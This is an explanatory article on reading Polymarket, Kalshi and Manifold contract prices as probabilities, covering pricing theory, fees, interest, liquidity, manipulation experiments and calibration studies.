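# Reading prediction-market prices as probabilities: Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold

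## What a contract price measures, and when it equals a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, as defined by written rules, and nothing otherwise. Its price is therefore between $0 and $1, and journalists, researchers and the exchanges themselves commonly read it as a probability. A contract priced at 30 cents has an implied probability of 30%. This practice predates today's platforms. The Iowa Electronic Markets opened in 1988 and later offered such contracts on US presidential elections. In 2002 and 2003, the betting site Tradesports listed contracts on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by a given date, and economists used their price as a running estimate of the chance of war. Many prices quoted today come from Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold.

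Each contract has two sides, Yes and No, one of which will pay $1. If Yes is priced at p, No is priced at 1 − p. Kalshi explains to newcomers that a person who buys Yes at 25 cents risks 25 cents to win 75.

A risk-neutral trader cares only about average profit. If such a trader thinks the event has probability q, buying Yes at price p gains 1 − p with probability q and loses p with probability 1 − q. The expected profit is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, which simplifies to q − p. The trader therefore buys Yes when the price is below q and sells Yes, which amounts to buying No, when the price is above q. For example, someone who believes the chance is 60% and pays 50 cents expects to make 10 cents a contract. If every trader held the same q, and there were no fees or lost interest, the price could settle only at q. But traders disagree, and few would have a reason to trade if they didn't.

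### How a price forms on the three platforms

Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, in a digital token tied to the dollar. Both run order books, which are public lists of the prices at which traders have offered to buy or sell. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the highest bid for Yes is 71 cents and the lowest ask is 74, a spread of 3 cents. The same book has a No bid of 26 cents and a No ask of 29, because offering to buy Yes at 71 is equivalent to offering to sell No at 29.

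The person who posts an offer and waits is the maker, and the person who accepts it is the taker. According to Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?*, the exchange never takes either side of a trade. Some makers are professionals who quote both a bid and an ask and earn the spread without much of an opinion on the event. In a 2024 filing with its regulator, Kalshi set out rewards for traders who continuously offer both quotes.

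Polymarket explains, under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities", that the price it displays is normally the midpoint of the bid and the ask. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, the site shows 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would get 34. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead. Polymarket creates new contracts when it matches an order for Yes at, say, 60 cents with an order for No at 40. The two payments add up to a dollar, which is exchanged for one Yes and one No. So for every Yes held, someone holds a No, and the theory below relies on this.

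Manifold runs on play money. Anyone can write a question, and its author normally decides how it resolves. New users get 1,000 units of the site currency, mana, and can buy more, but Manifold doesn't allow them to convert mana to cash. A real-money option called Sweepcash ended in March 2025. *Manifold Markets Review*, by Osieczanek, describes donations to approved charities as the only way for mana to leave the site as of November 2026. The donation option is less certain than the ban on cashing out, because a question that users were trading on Manifold in 2026 listed converting mana into donations among the changes the site might still make.

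Manifold has so many user-written questions that a bettor may find nobody to trade against. It fills a bet first from any offers that other users have posted and then from an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of Yes and No shares and always quotes a price. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, each trade must leave a weighted geometric mean of the numbers of Yes and No shares in the pool unchanged. With equal weights, the number of Yes shares times the number of No shares stays constant, and the price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

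Suppose the pool holds 100 Yes and 100 No shares, which puts Yes at 50%, and a bettor spends 50 mana on Yes. The program first turns the 50 mana into 50 new Yes and 50 new No shares. This is safe because a Yes and a No together always pay 1, as *Designing Prediction Markets* explains. The program then gives the bettor Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. The bettor ends up with 83.3 Yes shares at an average price of 0.60. Because the pool is small, this single bet moves the displayed probability from 50% to 69%.

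### Whose probability?

When traders disagree, the price is not always an average of their beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out a counterexample and complained that researchers had been vague about why the price should be an average.

Suppose traders are risk-neutral and each spends a $1 budget entirely on whichever side looks underpriced. (Budgets can differ if they are unrelated to beliefs.) If s is the share of traders whose belief is above the price p, then for each trader in the market, this group buys s/p Yes contracts and everyone else buys (1 − s)/(1 − p) No contracts. Each Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the two quantities must be equal, which happens only when s = p.

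At a price of 20 cents, then, 20% of the traders put the probability above 20% and the other 80% put it below. Their mean belief could still be anywhere from 4% to 36%. It is lowest if the optimistic fifth are all barely above 20% and everybody else is near zero (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). It is highest if the optimistic fifth are certain of the event and everybody else is just under 20% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%). In general, at a price of p dollars, the mean belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². Manski applied this to the contract on Saddam Hussein's removal by June 2003, which stood at 75 cents at the start of October 2002. The mean belief behind that price could have been anything from 56% to 94%.

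The interval has width 2p(1 − p), so it is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%, and it narrows toward either end. Manski concluded that prices near zero or one are very informative about the mean. That is true in percentage points, but for rare events people often care about the ratio between the bounds, which grows as the price falls. At 5 cents the bounds are 0.25% and 9.75%, a factor of 39, compared with a factor of 9 at 20 cents.

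The problem can remain even if traders learn from the price. If everyone moves part of the way from their own belief toward the price, each trader stays on the same side of it, so the market still clears at p, although the beliefs are now closer together.

### Traders who keep some money back

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that traders bet their whole budget. Hardly anybody does that on a contract priced at 20 cents because they think it is worth 21. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) instead modeled a trader who dislikes risk and chooses how much to bet.

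Their main case uses logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner and losing everything is infinitely bad. A trader with wealth w and belief q picks the number of contracts x that maximizes q log(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) log(w − xp). The answer is

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

A trader with $100 who thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening, and can buy Yes at 20 cents, buys 62.5 contracts for $12.50. Manski's trader would spend the full $100 on 500 contracts. A negative x means the trader buys No.

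Every Yes contract has a matching No, so these demands must sum to zero across all traders. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and cancels, so the sum of w(q − p) is zero. The price p is therefore the mean of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If wealth and belief are unrelated, this equals the unweighted mean, and a price of 20 cents means an average belief of 20%.

If traders' beliefs and wealth are related, the gap between the price and the average belief can be large. If a trader with $900 believes the probability is 10% and a trader with $100 believes it is 60%, the price is 15 cents, while the plain average of their beliefs is 35%. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) expresses the gap as the covariance of belief and wealth divided by mean wealth. An observer who knows only that the optimists are richer can still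 conclude that the price is above the average belief.

This result depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Economists often vary that assumption with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which is 0 for a risk-neutral trader, 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points and solved for the price under several values of γ and some other utility functions. The price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief. The gap was bigger with risk-neutral traders. If their beliefs run evenly from 15% to 25%, the mean is 20%, but Manski's rule puts the price at 22.7 cents. Gaps between the price and the mean belief grew when the range of beliefs doubled, and they were largest for prices near zero or one.

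They then tested a real price. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, the Tradesports contract on George W. Bush traded at 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. Using the public's beliefs as a proxy for the traders', they calculated the average belief that would fit both numbers. It ranged from 54.2% to 58.6% across their utility functions and three shapes of belief distribution, with the highest figure coming from Manski's assumptions. When traders had logarithmic utility or were more risk-averse, the average belief was always within one percentage point of the price. This is an easy test, as they partly concede, because the theory predicts the smallest error when the price is near 50 cents.

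Traders' attitudes to risk matter more when prices are low. Suppose half the traders put an event at 1% and half at 20%, with equal wealth, so that the mean belief is 10.5%. If the traders have logarithmic utility, the price is 10.5 cents. If they are risk-neutral and stake everything, it rises to 20 cents. If they have constant absolute risk aversion, their willingness to risk a given sum does not depend on their wealth. The demand formula that Wolfers and Zitzewitz list for such traders makes the price the average of their beliefs in log-odds, which is just under 5 cents. The same beliefs can therefore produce a fourfold range of prices, depending on how the traders feel about risk.

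He and Treich proved that logarithmic utility is the only utility function under which price equals mean belief for every distribution of beliefs. Other utility functions can still give equality for particular distributions. If beliefs are symmetric around 50% and only one price clears the market, the price is 50 cents whatever utility function the traders share. He and Treich also construct an asymmetric distribution for which equality holds when relative risk aversion, γ, is 2.

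They also showed that when beliefs are symmetric around a mean other than 50%, traders with γ below 1 pull the price toward 50 cents, and traders with γ above 1 push it toward the nearer extreme. If the average belief is accurate, the pull toward 50 cents produces the favorite-longshot bias, in which low-priced contracts win less often than their price implies and high-priced ones win more often.

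So it matters how cautious real traders are, and the evidence on that is thin. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared 1.4 million probability estimates from a free contest, in which players forecast every game of a National Football League season, with real-money prices on the same games. Prices tracked the average estimate closely and, where they differed, were further from 50 cents, which fits a γ of about 5. In a second comparison, between consumer survey answers about the stock market and option prices, the best fit was a γ of 1 or 2. The respondents were not the traders in either case, so these figures are rough, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat them as only suggestive. Still, both are at or above 1. If that is right, risk attitudes should produce the reverse of the favorite-longshot bias, and the usual bias, where it appears in market data, needs another explanation.

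Manski described his own assumptions as possibly a best case for reading prices as beliefs, while Wolfers and Zitzewitz called them the worst case. Wolfers and Zitzewitz are closer to right for a contract between 20 and 80 cents whose traders broadly agree, since the error is likely to be a percentage point or two. Manski's warning still applies when a contract is very cheap or very expensive, or when its traders are sharply divided.

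When a question has more than two possible answers, traders' disagreement about some of them can change the price of another on which they agree. He and Treich give an example with three outcomes and two traders who agree about the first. Suppose both traders give it a 40% chance, but the first trader gives the remaining outcomes chances of 10% and 50%, while the second gives them 50% and 10%. If both have constant absolute risk aversion and can bet on each outcome separately, the first outcome trades at about 47 cents. If they can bet only on a Yes/No contract for the first outcome, its price is 40 cents.

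### Hedgers and fans

All of this assumes that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the bet, which is often untrue. A homeowner on the coast loses money if a hurricane hits, so a contract that pays out when one does works as insurance. A dollar is worth more to people when they are otherwise worse off, so the homeowner will pay more than the probability for the contract, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Kalshi lists hedgers among its main types of trader and says they are typically willing to pay a slight premium.

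The size of the distortion depends on the stakes. For logarithmic traders with wealth w and mean belief m, who all gain an amount D if the event happens, He and Treich derive a price of wm / (w + D(1 − m)). Suppose each trader has $100 and believes the event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would cost each of them $30 (D = −30), the price is 26 cents. If it would bring each of them $30, the price is 16 cents. These distortions are large, but they require all traders to be exposed in the same direction. If the stakes average zero across traders and are unrelated to their beliefs, the effect disappears. A premium should therefore last mainly where an event would hurt most of the people in the market, or where few outsiders come in to sell the insurance.

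People also trade for fun or out of loyalty. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market in which everyone shares the same belief and bets only for excitement. The price in that market equals the shared belief. When many fans bet on one side, as with a popular baseball team, the price stays the same only if enough other people will take the opposite side, either for profit or for a cheaper bet.

### Average belief and accuracy

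A price can equal the traders' average belief and still be a poor forecast. Traders can agree that an event has a 20% chance, trade at 20 cents and be badly mistaken. A price can also forecast better because it differs from the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that if people with a record of good judgment grow richer, the wealth-weighted mean of beliefs may be more accurate than the unweighted mean.

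Treating traders' average belief as accurate requires a further assumption about how they form their beliefs. It is convenient to assume that each trader's belief is the truth plus independent random error, which averaging cancels out. But if traders have all read the same misleading article, they share an error that averaging doesn't remove. Manski suggested that surveying people, with payments that reward accurate answers, might be a better way to learn what they believe. A survey would measure beliefs more directly, including how much people disagree, which a price doesn't show. Finding out whether those beliefs are accurate would still require comparing past forecasts with what happened.

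## Getting from the displayed price to a range of probabilities

A reader usually sees one number, such as 18%. Turning it into a range of probabilities takes five steps: reading the resolution rules, finding the bid and the ask, adding fees, allowing for interest, and checking how much money it would take to move the price.

### Read the resolution rules

A contract pays according to its rules, so its price reflects the chance that it will be resolved as Yes under those rules, which can differ from the chance of the event in the headline. In 2025, Polymarket hosted a market on whether its own American site would go live by December 31, and the bets passed $59 million. In November the company quietly opened a regulated American exchange to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether this counted as going "live", and the question went to a blockchain vote, as Bloomberg Law's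 *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported. Anyone buying Yes at that point was largely betting on how the voters would interpret "live".

Disputes over a market's outcome can take a while to settle. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and others have a limited time to challenge it. If they do, the decision can go to a vote run by UMA, an outside blockchain project. Polymarket warns developers that such a vote can roll over into a later round.

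A small chance of a surprising ruling matters most for unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and the market has a 2% chance of resolving the wrong way whether or not it happens. The chance of a Yes resolution is then 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%. For an event with a 50% chance, the same errors cancel out.

Even a question with a numerical answer can depend on a definition. A company's valuation at its initial public offering (IPO) could be based on the offering price or on the closing price after the first day of trading. If the offering price implies a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 17% rise on the first day would bring it to about $1.75 trillion.

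### Find the bid and the ask

That difference would be a whole bracket in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on the AI company that makes Claude. On November 4, 2026, the market had eight outcomes, each with its own Yes and No. The page listed the price of buying each side, and a No price of 85 cents implies a Yes bid of 15 cents.

| Outcome | Yes bid | Yes ask | Displayed | Volume |
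|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 0.6¢ | 2.4¢ | 2% | $12,323 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 5.1¢ | 7.8¢ | 6% | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 62.7¢ | 68.3¢ | 66% | $67,976 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 15¢ | 21¢ | 18% | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 3.2¢ | 11.1¢ | 7% | $52,326 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.3¢ | 0.6¢ | <1% | $17,232 |
| Over $2.50 trillion | 0.2¢ | 0.3¢ | <1% | $12,378 |
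| No IPO by the end of 2027 | 0.7¢ | 2.5¢ | 2% | $10,447 |

The 18% for the $1.75–2.00 trillion bracket was the midpoint of a 15-cent bid and a 21-cent ask. For the leading bracket, the same page showed three figures that someone could have quoted as "Polymarket's odds" that day: 66% in the list of outcomes, 68% (the rounded ask) in its answers to common questions, and 62.8% in a written summary.

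The Yes asks for the seven valuation brackets add up to 111.5 cents, or 114 cents with the no-IPO outcome. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%, but their asks can total more than $1 without any confusion among traders. Buying one Yes share of each of the eight outcomes would cost $1.14 and return $1. Selling one of each would bring in 87.8 cents and require a $1 payout. Neither trade makes money, so nothing forces the totals closer to a dollar.

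Dividing each ask by the sum of the asks is a common fix, but it works badly here. It would turn the leading bracket's 68.3-cent ask into 59.9%, which is below the 62.7 cents a buyer was offering. The midpoints between bid and ask add up to 100.9 cents, so they need almost no adjustment.

### Add the fees

Polymarket charges takers a fee per contract of rate × p(1 − p), where p is the price in dollars, and charges makers nothing. Under the schedule that applied until November 20, 2026, the rate was 0.04 for politics, finance and technology, and zero for geopolitics. At the 0.04 rate, buying Yes at 21 cents cost another 0.04 × 0.21 × 0.79 dollars, or 0.66 cents, and selling at 15 cents cost 0.51 cents. A taker could therefore expect to profit from buying only if they thought the probability was above 21.7%, and from selling only if they thought it was below 14.5%. The displayed 18% corresponds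 to a range of roughly 14.5% to 21.7%, and most of that width comes from the spread.

Polymarket now uses a fee rate of 0.05 for technology, finance and elections and 0.01 for economics and the rest of politics, and still charges no fee on geopolitics. With the same quotes, the 0.05 rate would widen the range slightly, to between 14.4% and 21.8%. The range is narrower for the busiest takers because they can get up to 60% of their fees back.

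Kalshi's standard taker fee has the same form, 0.07 × p(1 − p) per contract, and Allium's *Kalshi Fees* notes that the exchange rounds the total up to the next cent. The fee for 100 contracts at 50 cents is $1.75. Makers also pay a fee on some markets. According to InGame, a gambling-industry news site, they once paid a flat 0.25 cents per contract, which was a quarter of the stake for anyone betting at 1 cent. Kalshi replaced the flat fee with 0.0175 × p(1 − p) per contract.

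Two people can also pay different fees for the same contract. At the time of whirligigbear's *A quick survey of prediction market fees*, customers who reached Kalshi through the brokerage app Robinhood paid a flat 2 cents a contract. Someone buying a 5-cent contract directly would pay a third of a cent. To expect a profit, the direct buyer needs to believe the chance is above 5.3%, and the Robinhood customer above 7%.

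These ranges cover the beliefs at which a taker would not trade, and they are not confidence intervals for the event. A trader whose belief falls inside the range can still act as a maker, for instance by bidding 17 cents and waiting. If enough traders did this, the spread would shrink, so a wide spread suggests that few are trying or that they fear trading with someone better informed.

Fees could also move the price itself. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models a market in which price would equal true probability if there were no fees. Its traders have logarithmic utility, and their beliefs are spread evenly around the truth. With a flat fee of 1 cent on both sides, most prices stayed close to the true probability, but those of the least likely events fell to about 15% below it, in relative terms. For these events, the fee is a larger share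 of the price of Yes than of No, so it discourages Yes buyers more. With Kalshi's formula, which charges less at extreme prices, the largest error was about 3%.

British exchanges such as Betfair and Smarkets instead charge a commission on winnings, which Whelan puts at 2%. If the rate were 7% and the price 20 cents, his formulas imply that people would buy Yes only if they believed the probability was above 21.2%, and No only if they believed it was below 18.9%. Kalshi's fee gives nearly the same limits and raises about the same revenue. The commission puts the upper limit slightly further from the price than the lower one, so it deters more Yes buyers than No buyers, and an unlikely event again trades a little below its probability. When Whelan charged only the winners, using Kalshi's formula at double the rate, unlikely events traded slightly above their probability.

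These effects are too small to matter to most readers, since 3% of a 5-cent price is 0.15 cents. A bigger worry is that the people with the most accurate beliefs may not trade. In Whelan's model, they stay out because the price is already too close to what they believe. The model still gives a good price because everyone else's errors cancel, but Whelan doubts that this will always happen in real markets.

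### Allow for interest

A trader who is certain that an event won't happen can buy No at 1 − p and collect $1 when the contract resolves. If that is three years away and the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the $1 is worth 1/1.04³, or 88.9 cents, today. Buying No is therefore worthwhile only if Yes costs more than 11.1 cents, so Yes can trade at 11 cents on an impossible event without giving anyone a reason to correct the price.

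The same reasoning works for any price p. Let G be what a dollar would grow to elsewhere by the time the contract resolves, which is 1.125 dollars in this example. If the platform pays no interest, buying Yes beats investing elsewhere only for a trader who believes the probability is above pG, and buying No does so only for one who believes it is below pG − (G − 1). For a price of 20 cents, these limits are 22.5% and 10%. The range between them is 12.5 points wide at any price, but for a cheap contract most of it lies below the price, so a low price on a distant event is more likely to be too high than too low.

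Page and Clemen built a model on this idea in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013). In Whelan's summary of the model, risk-neutral traders discount delayed payouts, and events with a probability below 50% trade above their actual probability. Most of the fees Whelan considers have the opposite effect. Page and Clemen also tested the prediction on prices from InTrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before contracts expired, but for events further off, unlikely outcomes were overpriced and likely ones underpriced. Only traders with a fairly low discount rate could profit from correcting this mispricing, which helps explain why it lasted.

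Interest from the platform removes most of the problem. In early December 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions. If money earns 4% elsewhere, a contract on an impossible event three years away can trade at no more than 1.4 cents, and a price of 20 cents corresponds to beliefs between 18.8% and 20.3%. But the rate can change at any time, and only US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250 qualify. whirligigbear couldn't find out whether people trading through Robinhood get the interest.

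Polymarket offers a 4% "holding reward", which it says is meant to keep long-term prices accurate. As of March 2026, the reward covered 13 political markets, including the 2028 US presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. None was about AI. The calculation without interest therefore applies to most long-dated Polymarket contracts.

The 4% benchmark is debatable. It is reasonable for a nearly riskless bet, but a trader who can't borrow cheaply and expects 10% from other investments would compare the bet with those. Without interest from the platform, such a trader wouldn't bet against an impossible event until its price reached 25 cents. With Kalshi's 3.5% interest, the threshold would still be about 17 cents.

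Many contracts pay Yes holders if an event happens by a deadline. Yes holders can be paid as soon as it happens, but No holders usually have to wait until the deadline, so the delay discourages No buyers more and keeps the Yes price higher. This hardly mattered in the Anthropic market, because traders expected an IPO within weeks. Six weeks of interest at 4% a year widens the range for the $1.75–2.00 trillion bracket by less than half a percentage point.

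### Check how much money would move the price

The bid and the ask may each apply to only a few dollars' worth of contracts. The order book shows how many contracts are on offer at each price, so a reader can calculate the cost of moving the market. Suppose sellers offer 300 contracts at 21 cents, 500 at 23 and 1,000 at 25. Buying them all costs $63 + $115 + $250 = $428 and raises the ask above 25 cents.

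On Manifold, the cost follows from the automated market maker's formula, if no other user has posted offers. In an equally weighted pool of y Yes and n No shares, moving the price from p to p′ costs

√(yn) × [√(p′/(1 − p′)) − √(p/(1 − p))].

Moving a Manifold market from 50% to 55% takes 10.6 mana when its pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, and 106 mana when it holds 1,000 of each.

Total volume is a poor substitute for this check. It counts past trades, and one contract that changes hands ten times counts ten times. Polymarket's page on the Anthropic market described $319,400 of volume as helping to ensure "a deep pool of market participants". Yet the bracket with the most volume, $127,216, had a 6-cent spread, while the $1.25–1.50 trillion bracket had less than a sixth of that volume and a spread of 2.7 cents. (Spreads tend to be narrower near zero, so this comparison isn't entirely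 fair to the busier bracket.)

Some volume may come from wash trading, in which one person trades with accounts they control. This raises the volume without putting money at risk. In October 2024 Fortune reported that researchers had found widespread wash trading on Polymarket. Fees now make it more expensive, but not by much at extreme prices. At a fee rate of 0.05, somebody trading with themselves at 99 cents pays about $500 for each $1 million of volume. Wash trades at the going price don't distort the implied probability, but they can make a thin market look busy.

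Some markets are deep enough that a large order barely moves the price. River Markets, which sells order routing, reports that a 50,000-contract order it ran on Kalshi cost only 0.11 cents a contract in worse prices, plus $598 in fees. In the thinnest markets, a few dollars can move the price, and the change can last.

The best evidence on that comes from Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi (*How manipulable are prediction markets?*, 2025) randomly assigned 817 of its play-money markets to three groups. The researchers bet on Yes in one group until each market's price had risen 5 percentage points, bet on No in another until it had fallen 5 points, and left the third group alone. They chose markets with at least 10 traders where such a bet would cost no more than 200 mana, worth $2 in charitable donations at the time. The bets carried no information, so a well-functioning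 market should have reversed the price changes.

The gap between markets whose prices had been raised and those whose prices had been lowered closed only partly. It began at about 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Averaging a week of prices would therefore do little to correct this kind of push, though it would smooth out a brief spike.

One possible explanation, from Rasooly and Rozzi, is that traders treat the price as evidence. Someone who sees 55% instead of 50% may raise their own estimate, and then has less reason to bet against the change. In their simulations, the price never moved back when traders fully adopted it as their own estimate. The field results fit this explanation. After a week, 47% of the change had disappeared in markets whose question was also on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave traders an independent estimate,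 compared with 23% in other markets. So few questions were shared that the difference could be chance.

The experiment also supports looking at recent trading activity. In markets with above-median trading over the previous 24 hours, the gap after a week was 4.9 points, compared with 8.1 in the others. Splitting the markets by total volume gave gaps of 6.9 and 8.1 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

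Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on Manifold's real-money Sweepcash markets, before those markets closed, to check whether play money explained the earlier results. They planned for 110 markets and shifts of 4 points up or down, and their average bet cost $15.72. Other traders again reversed part of the change, but prices stayed higher on average in the markets where they had bet on Yes. This is strong evidence about small markets and modest pushes, but much weaker evidence about a heavily traded election contract, where a 5-point push could cost a great deal and would attract people with the money to bet against it.

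A sudden move can also come from someone who knows the answer. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity brothers bought No, and Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. The contract resolved No, so a reader who dismissed the fall as manipulation would have had a worse forecast. Across 41.6 million Kalshi trades, Bartlett and O'Hara found that informed trades moved prices more in contracts about a single company or person than in contracts about economic data or asset prices.

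Both exchanges have rules against some of this trading. In March 2026, Polymarket clarified that users may not bet on stolen confidential information or on events whose outcome they can influence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). These rules may make trading fairer, but enforcing them against people who merely know the outcome would keep some accurate information out of the price.

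Readers can also be too suspicious of prices. *Manipulation and Mistrust in Prediction Markets* (2022) describes an experiment in which people acting as managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. They also made worse decisions when they wrongly suspected manipulation. Instead of relying on suspicion alone, a reader can check the order book and compare the price with an independent forecast of the same question.

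## How often prices have matched outcomes, with real money and play money

In August 2026, Kalshi traders gave a candidate named Hong a 95% chance of winning a Wisconsin primary, and Hong lost. One of Kalshi's founders answered critics that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). That is correct, but the same answer would fit any upset, and one result can't show whether a price of 95 cents meant a 95% chance.

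To test calibration, researchers group many settled contracts by price and calculate what share of each group paid out. If prices are well calibrated, about 30% of the contracts priced at 30 cents pay out. But someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can pass this test by forecasting 30% every day, which is useless for telling rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score also measures how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

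### Losses on cheap Kalshi contracts

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) tested 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They used the last price before each contract closed and, where they could, earlier prices at 24-hour intervals going back up to ten days. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and the average error shrank as closing approached. But prices also showed a favorite-longshot bias, meaning that cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied and expensive ones slightly more often. People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their stake on average.

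The errors in probability behind such losses are small. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time returns 3 cents on average, a 40% loss, although the price is only 2 percentage points too high. The person on the other side pays 95 cents for a No that wins 97% of the time, and gains about 2%. This also explains why the study found an average return of −20% before fees, even though traders were only passing money to one another. Averaging a 40% loss with a 2% gain gives −19%, because the average counts both returns equally even though the No buyer staked 19 times as much. The loss rates matter to people thinking of buying, but the relevant error for someone reading the price as a forecast is the 2 points.

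Takers lost 31% on average and makers 10%. Makers get better prices, and in this period Kalshi charged them no fees. They also bought fewer of the cheapest contracts than takers did. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

Heavier trading made little difference to the bias. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a line relating each Yes contract's profit to its price. With no bias, the line would be flat at zero. Over the full sample, its slope was 0.034. On the fitted line, Yes contracts at 5 cents won about 1.6 percentage points less often than their price implied, while those at 95 cents won about 1.5 points more often. The slope was 0.045 in the fifth of contracts with the least volume and between 0.032 and 0.039 in the other four fifths, with no steady decline as volume rose. The slope was lower in early 2025 than in 2024 (0.021 against 0.048), so the bias may be fading.

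### Why cheap contracts cost too much

Traders lose interest on money tied up in a contract, which can keep a distant longshot overpriced but can't explain much of the overpricing in contracts that close within ten days. Bürgi and colleagues instead combine disagreement among traders with a slight tendency to overestimate small chances. In their model, the average belief lies 9% of the way from the truth to 50%, so the average trader thinks an event with a 5% chance has a 9% chance. Beliefs vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Traders with extreme beliefs accept posted offers (takers), while more moderate traders post offers and wait (makers). Takers therefore overpay the most, but makers also lose money on cheap contracts because the average belief is itself too high.

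Disagreement alone doesn't fit the data. Without overestimation, the model predicts that makers profit, most of all on cheap contracts, where real makers lost money. This is a good argument, but it assumes that beliefs are equally spread out at every probability, which is hard to believe for an event with a 2% chance. Bürgi and colleagues also chose the size of the overestimation to match the returns, so they have shown that a small misperception would be enough to produce the bias, but not that it actually does.

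There are several rival explanations for overpriced longshots. Some people may enjoy longshots and buy a 5-cent contract knowing it is a bad bet, which would raise the price without anyone making a mistake. Fees and fear of better-informed traders could also contribute. Prices and outcomes alone can't separate these explanations, because mistaken buyers and buyers who bet for fun can push the price up in the same way.

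Professional traders have little incentive to correct the bias, whatever its cause. Makers' 2.6% return on expensive contracts had a standard deviation of 33%, and even the busiest tenth of contracts averaged only about $526,000 in total trading.

### Correcting for subject and horizon

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025, to estimate how a price p should be converted into a probability q:

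logit(q) = a + b·logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The formula raises the odds, p / (1 − p), to the power b and multiplies the result by eᵃ. If b, the calibration slope, is above 1, prices are too close to 50% and the correction moves them toward 0% or 100%. The intercept a raises or lowers every probability to correct for Yes winning more or less often overall than prices imply. If a = 0 and b = 1, the price needs no correction.

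Le's slopes for Kalshi differ a lot by subject and by horizon:

| Subject | 3–6 hours | 1–2 days | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
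| Entertainment | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it resolves has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power of 1.83, the slope for such contracts, gives corrected odds of 4.7, or a probability of about 83%. The same correction turns 20 cents into 7%. Sports prices need almost no correction within a week of the result. Weather prices a few hours ahead are too extreme, perhaps because traders overreact to forecasts. No row covers technology, so none fits a contract on AI.

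The 83% estimate is based on the slope alone and is probably too high. Political intercepts average close to zero, but they vary by horizon and trade size, and their typical absolute value is 0.21. An intercept of that size would change the estimate to 79% or 85%, depending on its sign.

How trades are weighted matters more. Le weights each trade by its number of contracts, so a trade of 1,000 contracts counts a thousand times as much as a trade of one. Counting every political trade equally lowers the slope at this horizon by 0.54, to about 1.29, and a price of 70 cents then corresponds to a 75% chance. To keep the mix of contracts the same, Le also checked 2,859 contracts that traded at every stage from over a month out to the last day. In that sample, the political slope between a day and a week out was 1.24, which puts the chance at 74% for the same price.

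The estimates are also less precise than you would expect from 353 million trades. All the trades on one election share one outcome, so they are far from independent. Standard errors that group trades by event are about 50 times as large as those that treat each trade as separate. After allowing for this, Le found that about half the variation in slopes was noise. The slope for politics was still higher than the average across subjects, but the gap shrank from 0.16 to 0.11.

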